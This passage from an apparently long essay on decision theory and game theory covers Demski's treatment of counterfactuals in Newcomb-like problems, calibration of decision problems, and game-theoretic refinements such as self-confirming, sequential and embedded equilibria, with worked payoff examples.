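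One of Demski's critics applies the same view to counterfactual mugging. If a perfect predictor exists, "should you pay?" is not a meaningful question, because you are already either the kind of agent that pays or the kind that doesn't. The most you can do is try to find out which. The critic thinks even one-boxers contradict themselves, because they advise people to choose one box in a world where the choice is already settled.

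Demski replies that researchers could test this. They could write several programs, copy each one exactly, including any random bits it uses, and let a predictor run the copies. Some programs would take one box and others two, and those that took one would get more money. Anyone designing a successful program would therefore have a real problem to solve, and some ways of thinking about it would work better than others.

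The critic accepts the experiment but distinguishes the designer from the program. The designer is like the author of a computer game, whom nobody inside the game can predict, while the program is like a character in the game and can't redesign itself. Demski sees no special place to draw this line. A person has an idea and writes a learning program, the program settles on a strategy, and the strategy selects an action. A predictor with the finished program can foresee the result wherever in this chain the reasoning took place. At each stage, a process compares alternatives, and a different comparison would have changed everything after it.

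Demski holds that counterfactuals are subjective, so the alternatives are imaginary, but the problem is real and the agent has to solve it. On this view, nothing forces the agent to decide as it does, because the agent is the computation that produces the decision. The critic replies that the agent is forced for that very reason, since the computation has only one possible output.

The two agree on nearly all the facts, including that the agent's reasoning fixes the output. They differ mainly about whether to call this a choice. The critic also suggests replacing "should you pay?" with "which agents gain more in this situation?", which compares different agents without supposing that any of them acted otherwise.

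### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* makes this comparison of agents part of the definition of a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe a problem by listing the agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions. Demski calls this description a decision-point, and defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions. A decision problem is then a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns what happened and how good it was, possibly with some randomness.

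To calculate the result, we can run the procedure at several decision points, including ones that a predictor only imagines. We can't inspect the procedure's code, so the definition excludes problems that punish an agent for how its program is written.

In counterfactual mugging, we toss a coin. Whichever way it lands, we run the procedure at the decision-point "the coin landed heads and the predictor wants $10". If the answer is "pay", the agent loses $10 on heads and gains $1,000,000 on tails. An agent whose procedure pays therefore gains $499,995 on average, and one whose procedure refuses gains nothing.

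The agent would have done whatever the procedure returns. This makes the problem precise, but it also assumes the fact about the agent that the predictor needs. The procedure's output at a decision-point that never arises is a real counterfactual in Demski's sense. Demski acknowledges that the essay's view isn't thoroughly subjectivist, but gives a different reason, that decision problems have objective probabilities. Demski doesn't consider this a defect, because somebody still has to imagine the problem.

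The definition also lets us ask whether an agent's beliefs are true of the problem once we put that agent into it. Demski calls this calibration and offers two versions:

- **Observation calibration.** At a decision-point where the agent observes o, its probability for any claim x must equal P(x | o), the true probability of x given o when this procedure is in the problem. If o never really happens, there is no constraint.
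- **Subjective-state calibration.** Whenever we run the procedure with a certain set of beliefs, those beliefs must match how often things are true when we run it with them. This includes runs in a predictor's imagination.

Transparent Newcomb shows how they differ. You can see into two boxes, a small one containing $1,000 and a large one. The predictor works out what you would do if you saw money in the large box. If you would take only the large box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise, the predictor leaves it empty. You see that the large box is full. Should you take both boxes?

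CDT and EDT both say yes, because you can see that both boxes contain money. UDT says you should leave the small box. FDT gives the same advice as UDT, and Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane". If we consider only the decision-point, it does look like throwing away $1,000. But when we run each procedure through the whole problem, we get these results:

| On seeing a full large box, the procedure would | What the predictor does | What the agent gets |
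|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | Leaves the large box empty | $1,000 |
| Leave the small box | Fills the large box | $1,000,000 |

(The first agent sees an empty large box and takes the $1,000.) An agent that would take both boxes never really sees a full large box, so observation calibration doesn't constrain its beliefs in that situation. An agent that would leave the small box does see a full large box, and is right to believe that it's full. The problem is therefore calibrated for both agents, and we can fairly compare their winnings.

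The problem is not subjective-state calibrated for an agent that would take both boxes. When the predictor imagines this agent looking at a full box, the imagined agent is certain that the box is full, but the real box is empty. Demski repairs this by letting the agent believe only that the box appears full, and requiring its belief about whether the box really is full to be accurate.

This can change CDT's advice. Suppose the agent wants its real counterpart to be rich and would take both boxes. The large box is then never full in reality, so the agent should be certain of existing only in the predictor's imagination. But then leaving the small box would cause the predictor to fill the large one, so the agent should leave the small one. Neal's argument about simulated participants is similar.

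Demski sees a disadvantage in this version of calibration, because it requires us to decide how an agent should divide its credence between being real and being imagined, which is itself controversial. Even a predictor that imagines a situation and then ignores the result can change what the agent should believe.

### Smokers who follow causal decision theory

In the Smoking Lesion, mentioned earlier with Troll Bridge, cancer is caused by a lesion, not by smoking, and you prefer to smoke whether or not you have the lesion. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 18% of the population are smokers with the lesion and 8% are smokers without it, so 69% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 3% of non-smokers (2 in 74).

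CDT recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't cause cancer. Everybody who follows CDT smokes, with or without the lesion, so 20% of these smokers have the lesion and there are no non-smokers to compare them with. A follower of CDT who knows this can't believe that the 69% applies to people like them. The problem isn't calibrated for CDT on either definition.

If EDT followed the statistics and recommended that everybody abstain, the correlation would disappear in the same way. But EDT might not recommend abstaining. According to the "tickle defence", the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge. Someone who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives them no more. EDT then recommends smoking too.

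One reader of *Coherent Care* had the opposite intuition about which problem is defective, because a person with the lesion might resist the urge to smoke, which leaves some room for choice, whereas taking both boxes after seeing a full one would contradict the predictor's accuracy. This isn't a defect in Transparent Newcomb, because the predictor's rule is a function that gives a result for every procedure, and an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one. The Smoking Lesion specifies a correlation between the lesion and the choice, but whether that correlation exists depends on which procedure people use.

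According to Demski, we can compare two procedures on a problem that is calibrated for both. A problem that is miscalibrated for one of them can still count, usually in that procedure's favour, because the procedure can't make a mistake in a situation that never arises for it. Demski allows that in some cases the procedure may be at fault instead.

Observation calibration gives probability zero to any action the agent won't take, so EDT's conditional expectation for that action is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski suggests either assuming a small chance of every action or applying calibration only to claims that aren't about actions.

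### Lewis's objection and the cost of a prior

Lewis had considered and rejected something like calibration in his 1981 article on causal decision theory. He accepted that the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover what is rational for a "partly rational" agent, who may not know their own motives.

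Demski attributes the disagreement to different purposes. Lewis wants to give good advice to whoever needs it, while someone designing an agent has no reason to make it lack self-knowledge. Lewis's point seems right about people. A smoker who reads the 69% figure may have no idea which decision theory they follow, and still has to decide whether to smoke. Demski concedes that assuming calibration is unrealistic, since agents can be badly mistaken and some never learn better, but would replace that assumption only with an account of what agents can learn about their situation and themselves, because it is unfair to blame a decision theory when an agent acts badly on false beliefs.

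Another response is that UDT and its rivals don't really disagree. MacAskill suggests that refusing could be the right act even though it is better to be the kind of person who pays. Demski objects that an agent's decisions at different times normally serve shared purposes, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. This is a consistency condition within one agent, but it doesn't necessarily require paying. In a proposal that Demski hasn't fully worked out, an agent may care only about the world it turns out to live in. How the coin landed is then part of what it values, so it can refuse without conflict.

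UDT also needs information that its rivals don't. CDT and EDT work from the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, causal information), but after heads those beliefs no longer contain the original probability of heads. UDT has to get it from a prior. With h for the prior probability of heads, paying is worth

−10h + 1,000,000(1 − h),

which is positive only if h is below about 0.99999. *Coherent Care* points out that a decision problem doesn't supply the prior, so the procedure has to bring its own. For each observation-calibrated problem, UDT can define a procedure that does best, but it doesn't define a single procedure that does best in all of them.

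The prior also has to cover predictors the agent might have met instead. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor who rewards people for being unwilling to pay the first. Suppose this reward is also $1,000,000 and the agent's prior gives probability q to meeting the second predictor and 1 − q to meeting the first. Paying is worth $499,995(1 − q) and refusing is worth $1,000,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about one third. An updateless agent has to use this q even after it has met the first predictor. Another commenter found it obviously wrong to rely on an old prior in this way.

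The choice of prior is hardest when the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain digit of pi is odd. An agent whose prior already includes the digit refuses whenever it is asked to pay, while an agent whose prior treats the digit as unknown pays. Demski thinks it is sensible to refuse when the predictor uses the first digit of pi. For the fifth digit, Demski says we can't call either answer simply right or wrong, although an agent that refused such offers forever would be making a mistake.

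## Beliefs about moves that are never made in games

In a game, a player's best move often depends on how other players would respond to moves that nobody ends up making. For decades, game theorists have mostly treated these responses as beliefs and debated which consistency conditions those beliefs must meet.

A simple entry game shows why they need conditions at all. One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, decides whether to join it. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can either accommodate it or start a price war:

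| | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 4 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

If the entrant thinks the incumbent would fight with probability q, it values entering at

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q,

so it stays out whenever q is above two thirds. It then never finds out what the incumbent would have done. As with some of the earlier beliefs about untaken actions, playing again every year won't correct a mistake.

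### Fitting what players observe

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require each player's strategy to be a best response to their beliefs about their opponents' play, and require those beliefs to be correct about everything that happens when everyone follows their strategies. Beliefs about moves that are never made can be wrong. An entrant who expects a fight and stays out therefore satisfies the definition even if the incumbent would have accommodated it. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs of this kind "superstitions".

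A Nash equilibrium requires more, because each strategy has to be a best response to the other players' actual strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, so the incumbent's includes what it would do if the entrant came in. The entrant stays out in a Nash equilibrium only if the incumbent plans to fight with probability two thirds or more. This plan doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as the entrant stays out. In both cases, someone who only watches the market sees that the entrant never enters.

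Bonanno points out in *Rational play in games* that, with three players, self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium can allow different outcomes, because two players can disagree about a move that the third never makes. Suppose firms A and B share a market under an agreement and earn 1 each. If either breaks the agreement, a judge who can't tell which of them did it awards 3 to one firm and nothing to the other. A keeps the agreement because it expects the judge to favour B, and B keeps it because it expects the judge to favour A. Since the judge never has to rule, neither firm sees evidence against its expectation, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. But if *a* is the probability that the judge would favour A, then A is right to keep the agreement only if 3*a* ≤ 1, and B only if 3(1 − *a*) ≤ 1. No value of *a* satisfies both, so the firms can't both keep the agreement in a Nash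 equilibrium.

Someone who knew both firms' beliefs but nothing about the judge could still see that the beliefs conflict. Requiring players to agree about unplayed moves therefore restricts what they can believe, though it doesn't determine what they should agree on. Conditions that guarantee a Nash outcome are also harder to state than they seem. Levine and Fudenberg proposed a set of conditions on beliefs, and 17 years later Kamada (2010) gave a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

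### Fitting the other players' interests

The incumbent's plan to fight is strange, because once the entrant is in, fighting gives the incumbent −1 instead of 2. Reinhard Selten's notion of subgame perfection excludes such plans. A subgame is part of the game that begins at a point where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far, and that can be played as a game on its own. Selten required the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

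The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame with one player, whose only best choice is to accommodate. The entrant should therefore expect a payoff of 2 from entering, so it enters. In this equilibrium the counterfactual "if the entrant came in, the incumbent would fight" is false, because accommodating gives the incumbent a higher payoff and we assume the incumbent would act on its payoffs.

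An entrant can use this argument only if it knows those payoffs. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that self-confirming equilibrium ignores such knowledge. To account for it, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) refined the concept so that players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict responses they never see. Under this refinement, an entrant that knows the incumbent prefers 2 to −1 can no longer stay out for fear of a fight, but one that does not know what a price war would cost the incumbent still can.

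### Limits of small mistakes

Subgame perfection helps less when a player doesn't know exactly what has happened. Suppose demand is high or low with equal probability, and neither firm knows which. Fighting now gives the incumbent 3 if demand is low and −5 if it is high, which still averages −1. The other payoffs are unchanged. The incumbent's decision no longer begins a subgame, because the incumbent doesn't know the demand. The only subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight is now subgame perfect.

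Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, deal with such cases by specifying what each player would believe at every point where they might have to move. Every decision then has to be optimal given those beliefs, even at points nobody reaches. Let p be the probability of low demand in the incumbent's eyes after an entry. Fighting is worth

3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5,

which is better than 2 if p is above 7/8. So the incumbent can still plan to fight, provided it would take an entry as a sign of low demand. This would be an odd inference, because the entrant doesn't know the demand either. But Bayes' rule doesn't forbid it, because entry has probability zero and the rule gives 0/0.

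A further requirement, which Kreps and Wilson call consistency, does forbid it. (It is unrelated to the statisticians' rule of the same name.) Imagine that the entrant comes in by mistake with a small probability ε. It can't see the demand, so ε is the same whether demand is high or low, and

P(low | entry) = 0.5ε / (0.5ε + 0.5ε) = 0.5,

however small ε is. Beliefs are consistent if they are limits of beliefs calculated in this way as all the mistakes shrink to zero. The incumbent must therefore keep p at 0.5, fighting is worth −1, and the entrant comes in. One of the remedies for the five-and-ten problem uses the same device for a single agent.

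Consistency settles much less if it isn't clear which mistake would be the likelier one. Suppose demand is known, but the entrant can build a small plant or a large one, and the incumbent sees only that it has entered. Fighting gives the incumbent 3 against a small plant and −5 against a large one, and costs the entrant 1 either way. If the incumbent accommodates, it gets 2, and the entrant gets 1 with a small plant and 2 with a large one. If the entrant stays out but would build a small plant by mistake with probability ε and a large one with probability ε², then

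P(small | entry) = ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε),

which approaches 1. The incumbent would fight, so the entrant is right to stay out. But there is another sequential equilibrium in which the entrant builds a large plant, as the incumbent expects, and the incumbent accommodates it. The definition allows both.

This freedom has bothered game theorists. Milchtaich objects that sequential equilibrium imposes a single system of beliefs on all the players, even though the choice of system can be arbitrary. In *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed that consistent beliefs can fail to fit any alternative account of how everyone was playing, although Kreps and Wilson had thought they would always fit one.

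The incumbent could also treat a surprising entry as deliberate. A small plant never makes sense for the entrant, since it earns less than a large one if the incumbent accommodates and loses just as much if the incumbent fights. An incumbent who sees an entry and still believes the entrant is rational should conclude that the plant is large, and accommodate. Game theorists call this forward induction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) interpret it as a policy for revising beliefs, based on what they call strong belief. A player who strongly believes that an opponent is rational keeps believing it until the opponent does something no rational player could do.

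### An opponent who has just done something irrational

Sometimes an opponent does exactly that, or at least the argument for a player's strategy requires asking what would happen if they did. The usual example is Robert Rosenthal's centipede game. In the four-move version, Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
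| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction starts from the end. Bob would stop at move 4, because he gets 6 by stopping and 5 by continuing. Expecting this, Ann would stop at move 3 to get 4 instead of 3. Bob would therefore stop at move 2, so Ann stops at move 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would have done better by continuing to the end.

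Aumann (1994), in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, proved that this outcome follows, in any game where players move in turn and see every move, if the players' rationality is common knowledge. (Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

The difficulty is what Bob should think if Ann continues at move 1. By the theorem, a rational Ann in these circumstances stops, so he has just seen something that wasn't supposed to happen. Suppose he now gives probability r to her continuing again at move 3. If he continues and plans to stop at move 4, he expects

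3(1 − r) + 6r = 3 + 3r,

which is more than the 4 he would get by stopping if r is above one third. And if Ann can foresee that he would reason like this, she should continue at move 1, because she can then stop at move 3 with 4 instead of 2. So it may be rational for her to make the "irrational" move. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues along these lines that rational players would not necessarily stick to backward induction after someone had departed from it.

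According to Samet's *Counterfactuals in Wonderland* (1997), each of Aumann's players relies on the counterfactual knowledge that if they had left the path of backward induction, everybody would have followed a new one from there. Aumann ensures this by assuming that the players are "substantively" rational, meaning that they would choose rationally at every one of their moves, even those they know they will never reach.

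Stalnaker agreed in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that deliberation involves situations the agent knows will never arise. But he constructed a model in which the players' rationality is common knowledge and backward induction fails. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right, because they interpret "if this move were reached" differently.

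A three-move game shows the difference. Ann and Bob each get 2 if Ann stops at move 1, 1 if Bob stops at move 2, 0 if Ann stops at move 3, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, both should continue at every move. But suppose Ann stops at move 1 because she knows that Bob would stop at move 2. He would stop because, if Ann continued at move 1, he would conclude that she makes mistakes and expect her to make another by stopping at move 3. In fact, she would continue.

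Ann and Bob are both rational by Stalnaker's definition, but not by Aumann's. Halpern adds to Aumann's model a function that picks out, for each state of the world and each point in the game, the closest state in which play reaches that point. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives Stalnaker's definition in these terms. A player is substantively rational if, for each of their moves, they are rational in the closest state where they get to make it. In the closest state where Bob moves, he has a low opinion of Ann, so stopping is rational for him, and Ann is right to stop before him. On Aumann's reading, getting to move wouldn't change Bob's opinion of Ann's later play. He would still know that she would continue at move 3, so stopping would be irrational.

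This is the old question of which facts to hold fixed. One can keep either Bob's beliefs about what Ann would do later or the way he draws conclusions from what she has done. Neither the payoffs nor common knowledge of rationality settles which to keep. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, concludes that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. By then the literature was divided. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists some papers which conclude that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction, others which conclude that it is problematic or inconsistent in games like these, and still others which conclude that the standard models are incomplete.

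*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) avoids the question for that game by assuming only that it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the moves they actually reach. If the latest move that play could reach under this assumption were move 3, Bob would know at move 2 that continuing would end the game at move 3 and give him 3. He could get 4 by stopping, so he would be choosing irrationally at a move he actually reached. A similar argument excludes moves 2 and 4, so Ann stops at once.

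The proof doesn't depend on what Bob should think of Ann if she did something impossible. It does compare Bob's move with one he doesn't make, but the rules of the game specify what he would get by stopping. Aumann points out that the weaker assumption isn't enough for backward induction in every game, so this approach avoids the troublesome counterfactual only in special cases.

### Cooperating in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma

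In all these games, somebody moves first and somebody else could respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. With the payoffs in Bonanno, *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the game is:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 believes that player 2 will cooperate if player 1 cooperates and defect if player 1 defects, player 1 expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperating is then rational, if a choice is rational whenever it is best by the player's own preferences and beliefs. Bonanno finds that the usual principles for revising beliefs don't exclude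 player 1's beliefs either, since they require only coherence.

People who think the beliefs are irrational say they give player 1's choice a causal influence it can't have. Bonanno turns this objection into an extra condition, that when a player supposes taking a different action, the set of actions they think the other player might be taking must not change. The condition restricts beliefs, but the reason for it is a view about causation. Not everyone accepts the condition. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) develops a logic for players whose beliefs about others may change if they switch their own strategy, and distinguishes what a player believes from what they would still believe after switching.

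Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make room for such beliefs in a new kind of equilibrium. They start from the subjective Nash equilibrium of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which has two conditions:

- Each player's policy is a best response to that player's own model of their surroundings, including the other players.
- The model and the policy together predict exactly the pattern of play that occurs.

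As in a self-confirming equilibrium, a player can be wrong about what would happen after actions they never take. In the new version, the subjective embedded equilibrium, a player's model also predicts the player's own actions, and the second condition requires it to be right about those too. Each player follows EDT, so an action can be evidence about what similar players are doing.

If both players are certain to cooperate, the conditional expectation of defecting is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with a "conditional completion". They take a sequence of models that give every action some probability and that converge to the player's actual model, and they use the limits of the conditional probabilities. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, let the models in the sequence say

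P(both cooperate) = 1 − ε and P(both defect) = ε.

The probability that the other player defects, given that you do, is then ε/ε = 1 for every positive ε, and so also in the limit. Defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so both players cooperate. Both predicted this, so nothing contradicts their beliefs, and mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Another completion of the same beliefs makes defecting the better choice. If each player defects by mistake with probability ε, independently of the other, the probability that the other cooperates given that you defect is 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. Defecting is then worth 3, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Both sequences converge to certainty that both players cooperate, so the observed play supports them equally.

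The independent mistakes are an example of what Meulemans and colleagues call decoupled beliefs, where your expectations about the other players don't depend on your own action. They prove that a subjective embedded equilibrium with decoupled beliefs is also a subjective Nash equilibrium. In repeated games where players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs, some ordinary Nash equilibrium then produces the same play.

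They also describe how players could come to have coupled beliefs. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Suppose that each begins with a credence of 0.2 that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise regards the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool as its own. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from this pool would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the credence that the other is a copy is

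0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8m²) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8m).

With the payoffs above, cooperating looks better once this exceeds one half, which happens when m falls below 0.25. So the agents defect for a while, notice that they always do the same thing, and cooperate from then on. If policies that always defect have so much prior weight that m never falls below 0.25, the agents defect forever. Both results are equilibria in the limit, and the prior determines which one the agents reach.

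The conditions are even weaker if players also have to learn their payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, and likewise a subjective Nash equilibrium. Each player only has to believe that any departure from their policy would be disastrous. In the entry game, an entrant who knows the payoffs can expect to lose at most 1. One who doesn't know them could stay out of a market where everyone would welcome it because it believes it would lose a million by entering.

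### What would make a belief about an unplayed move correct?

Self-confirming equilibrium places no conditions on beliefs about moves that are never made, so it doesn't need an objective basis for them. Nash equilibrium seems to need one, because the entrant has to be right about how the incumbent would respond. The usual candidate is the incumbent's strategy. But Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2011), in *Strategies and Interactive Beliefs in Dynamic Games*, argue that nobody can irrevocably choose a strategy or observe one, and that a strategy is just a player's beliefs about what they would do in various situations. On this view, the entrant is right if its expectation agrees with the incumbent's expectation about itself, which is a consistency condition between two parties. Both could still be wrong if the incumbent would respond differently when the moment came.

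*A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (Bonanno 2014) does without strategies. Its models include only the beliefs players have when they actually have to move, about what will happen if they take each available action. If the players are rational, believe that later players will be rational, believe that later players will believe this of those after them, and so on, the result is backward induction. In the entry game, the entrant believes that the incumbent will accommodate it if it enters, so it enters. The model doesn't have to specify what the incumbent would have done in a situation that didn't arise. But before choosing, the entrant still needs a belief about what will happen if it takes each of its options, like the hypotheticals that Dawid allows a doctor.

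Bonanno's essay on the Prisoner's Dilemma explains why game theorists can usually leave the facts aside. Ann wants hot water, and somebody has swapped the labels on the taps without her knowledge. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", she would get hot water, but it is rational for her to turn on the one marked "hot". The rationality of her choice depends on her beliefs, even though the plumbing determines whether she gets what she wants.

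Meulemans and colleagues also define a less subjective version of their equilibrium, in which all players share one distribution describing how their policies might depend on each other, and use it to evaluate actions they never take. This excludes some patterns of play that private beliefs would support. Other writers call equilibria of this type "objective", but Meulemans and colleagues prefer "common knowledge", because the players still have to assume something about what would happen if one of them acted differently. Classical game theory also relies on such an assumption, which is that everyone else's policy would stay the same.

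An onlooker could test some of these assumptions by paying a player to make the missing move. If the onlooker offers the entrant enough money to enter, everyone will see whether the incumbent fights. This test doesn't work for two copies who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the onlooker pays only one of them to defect, the two are no longer in the same situation, so the other's response doesn't show what it would have done if its copy had defected without being paid.
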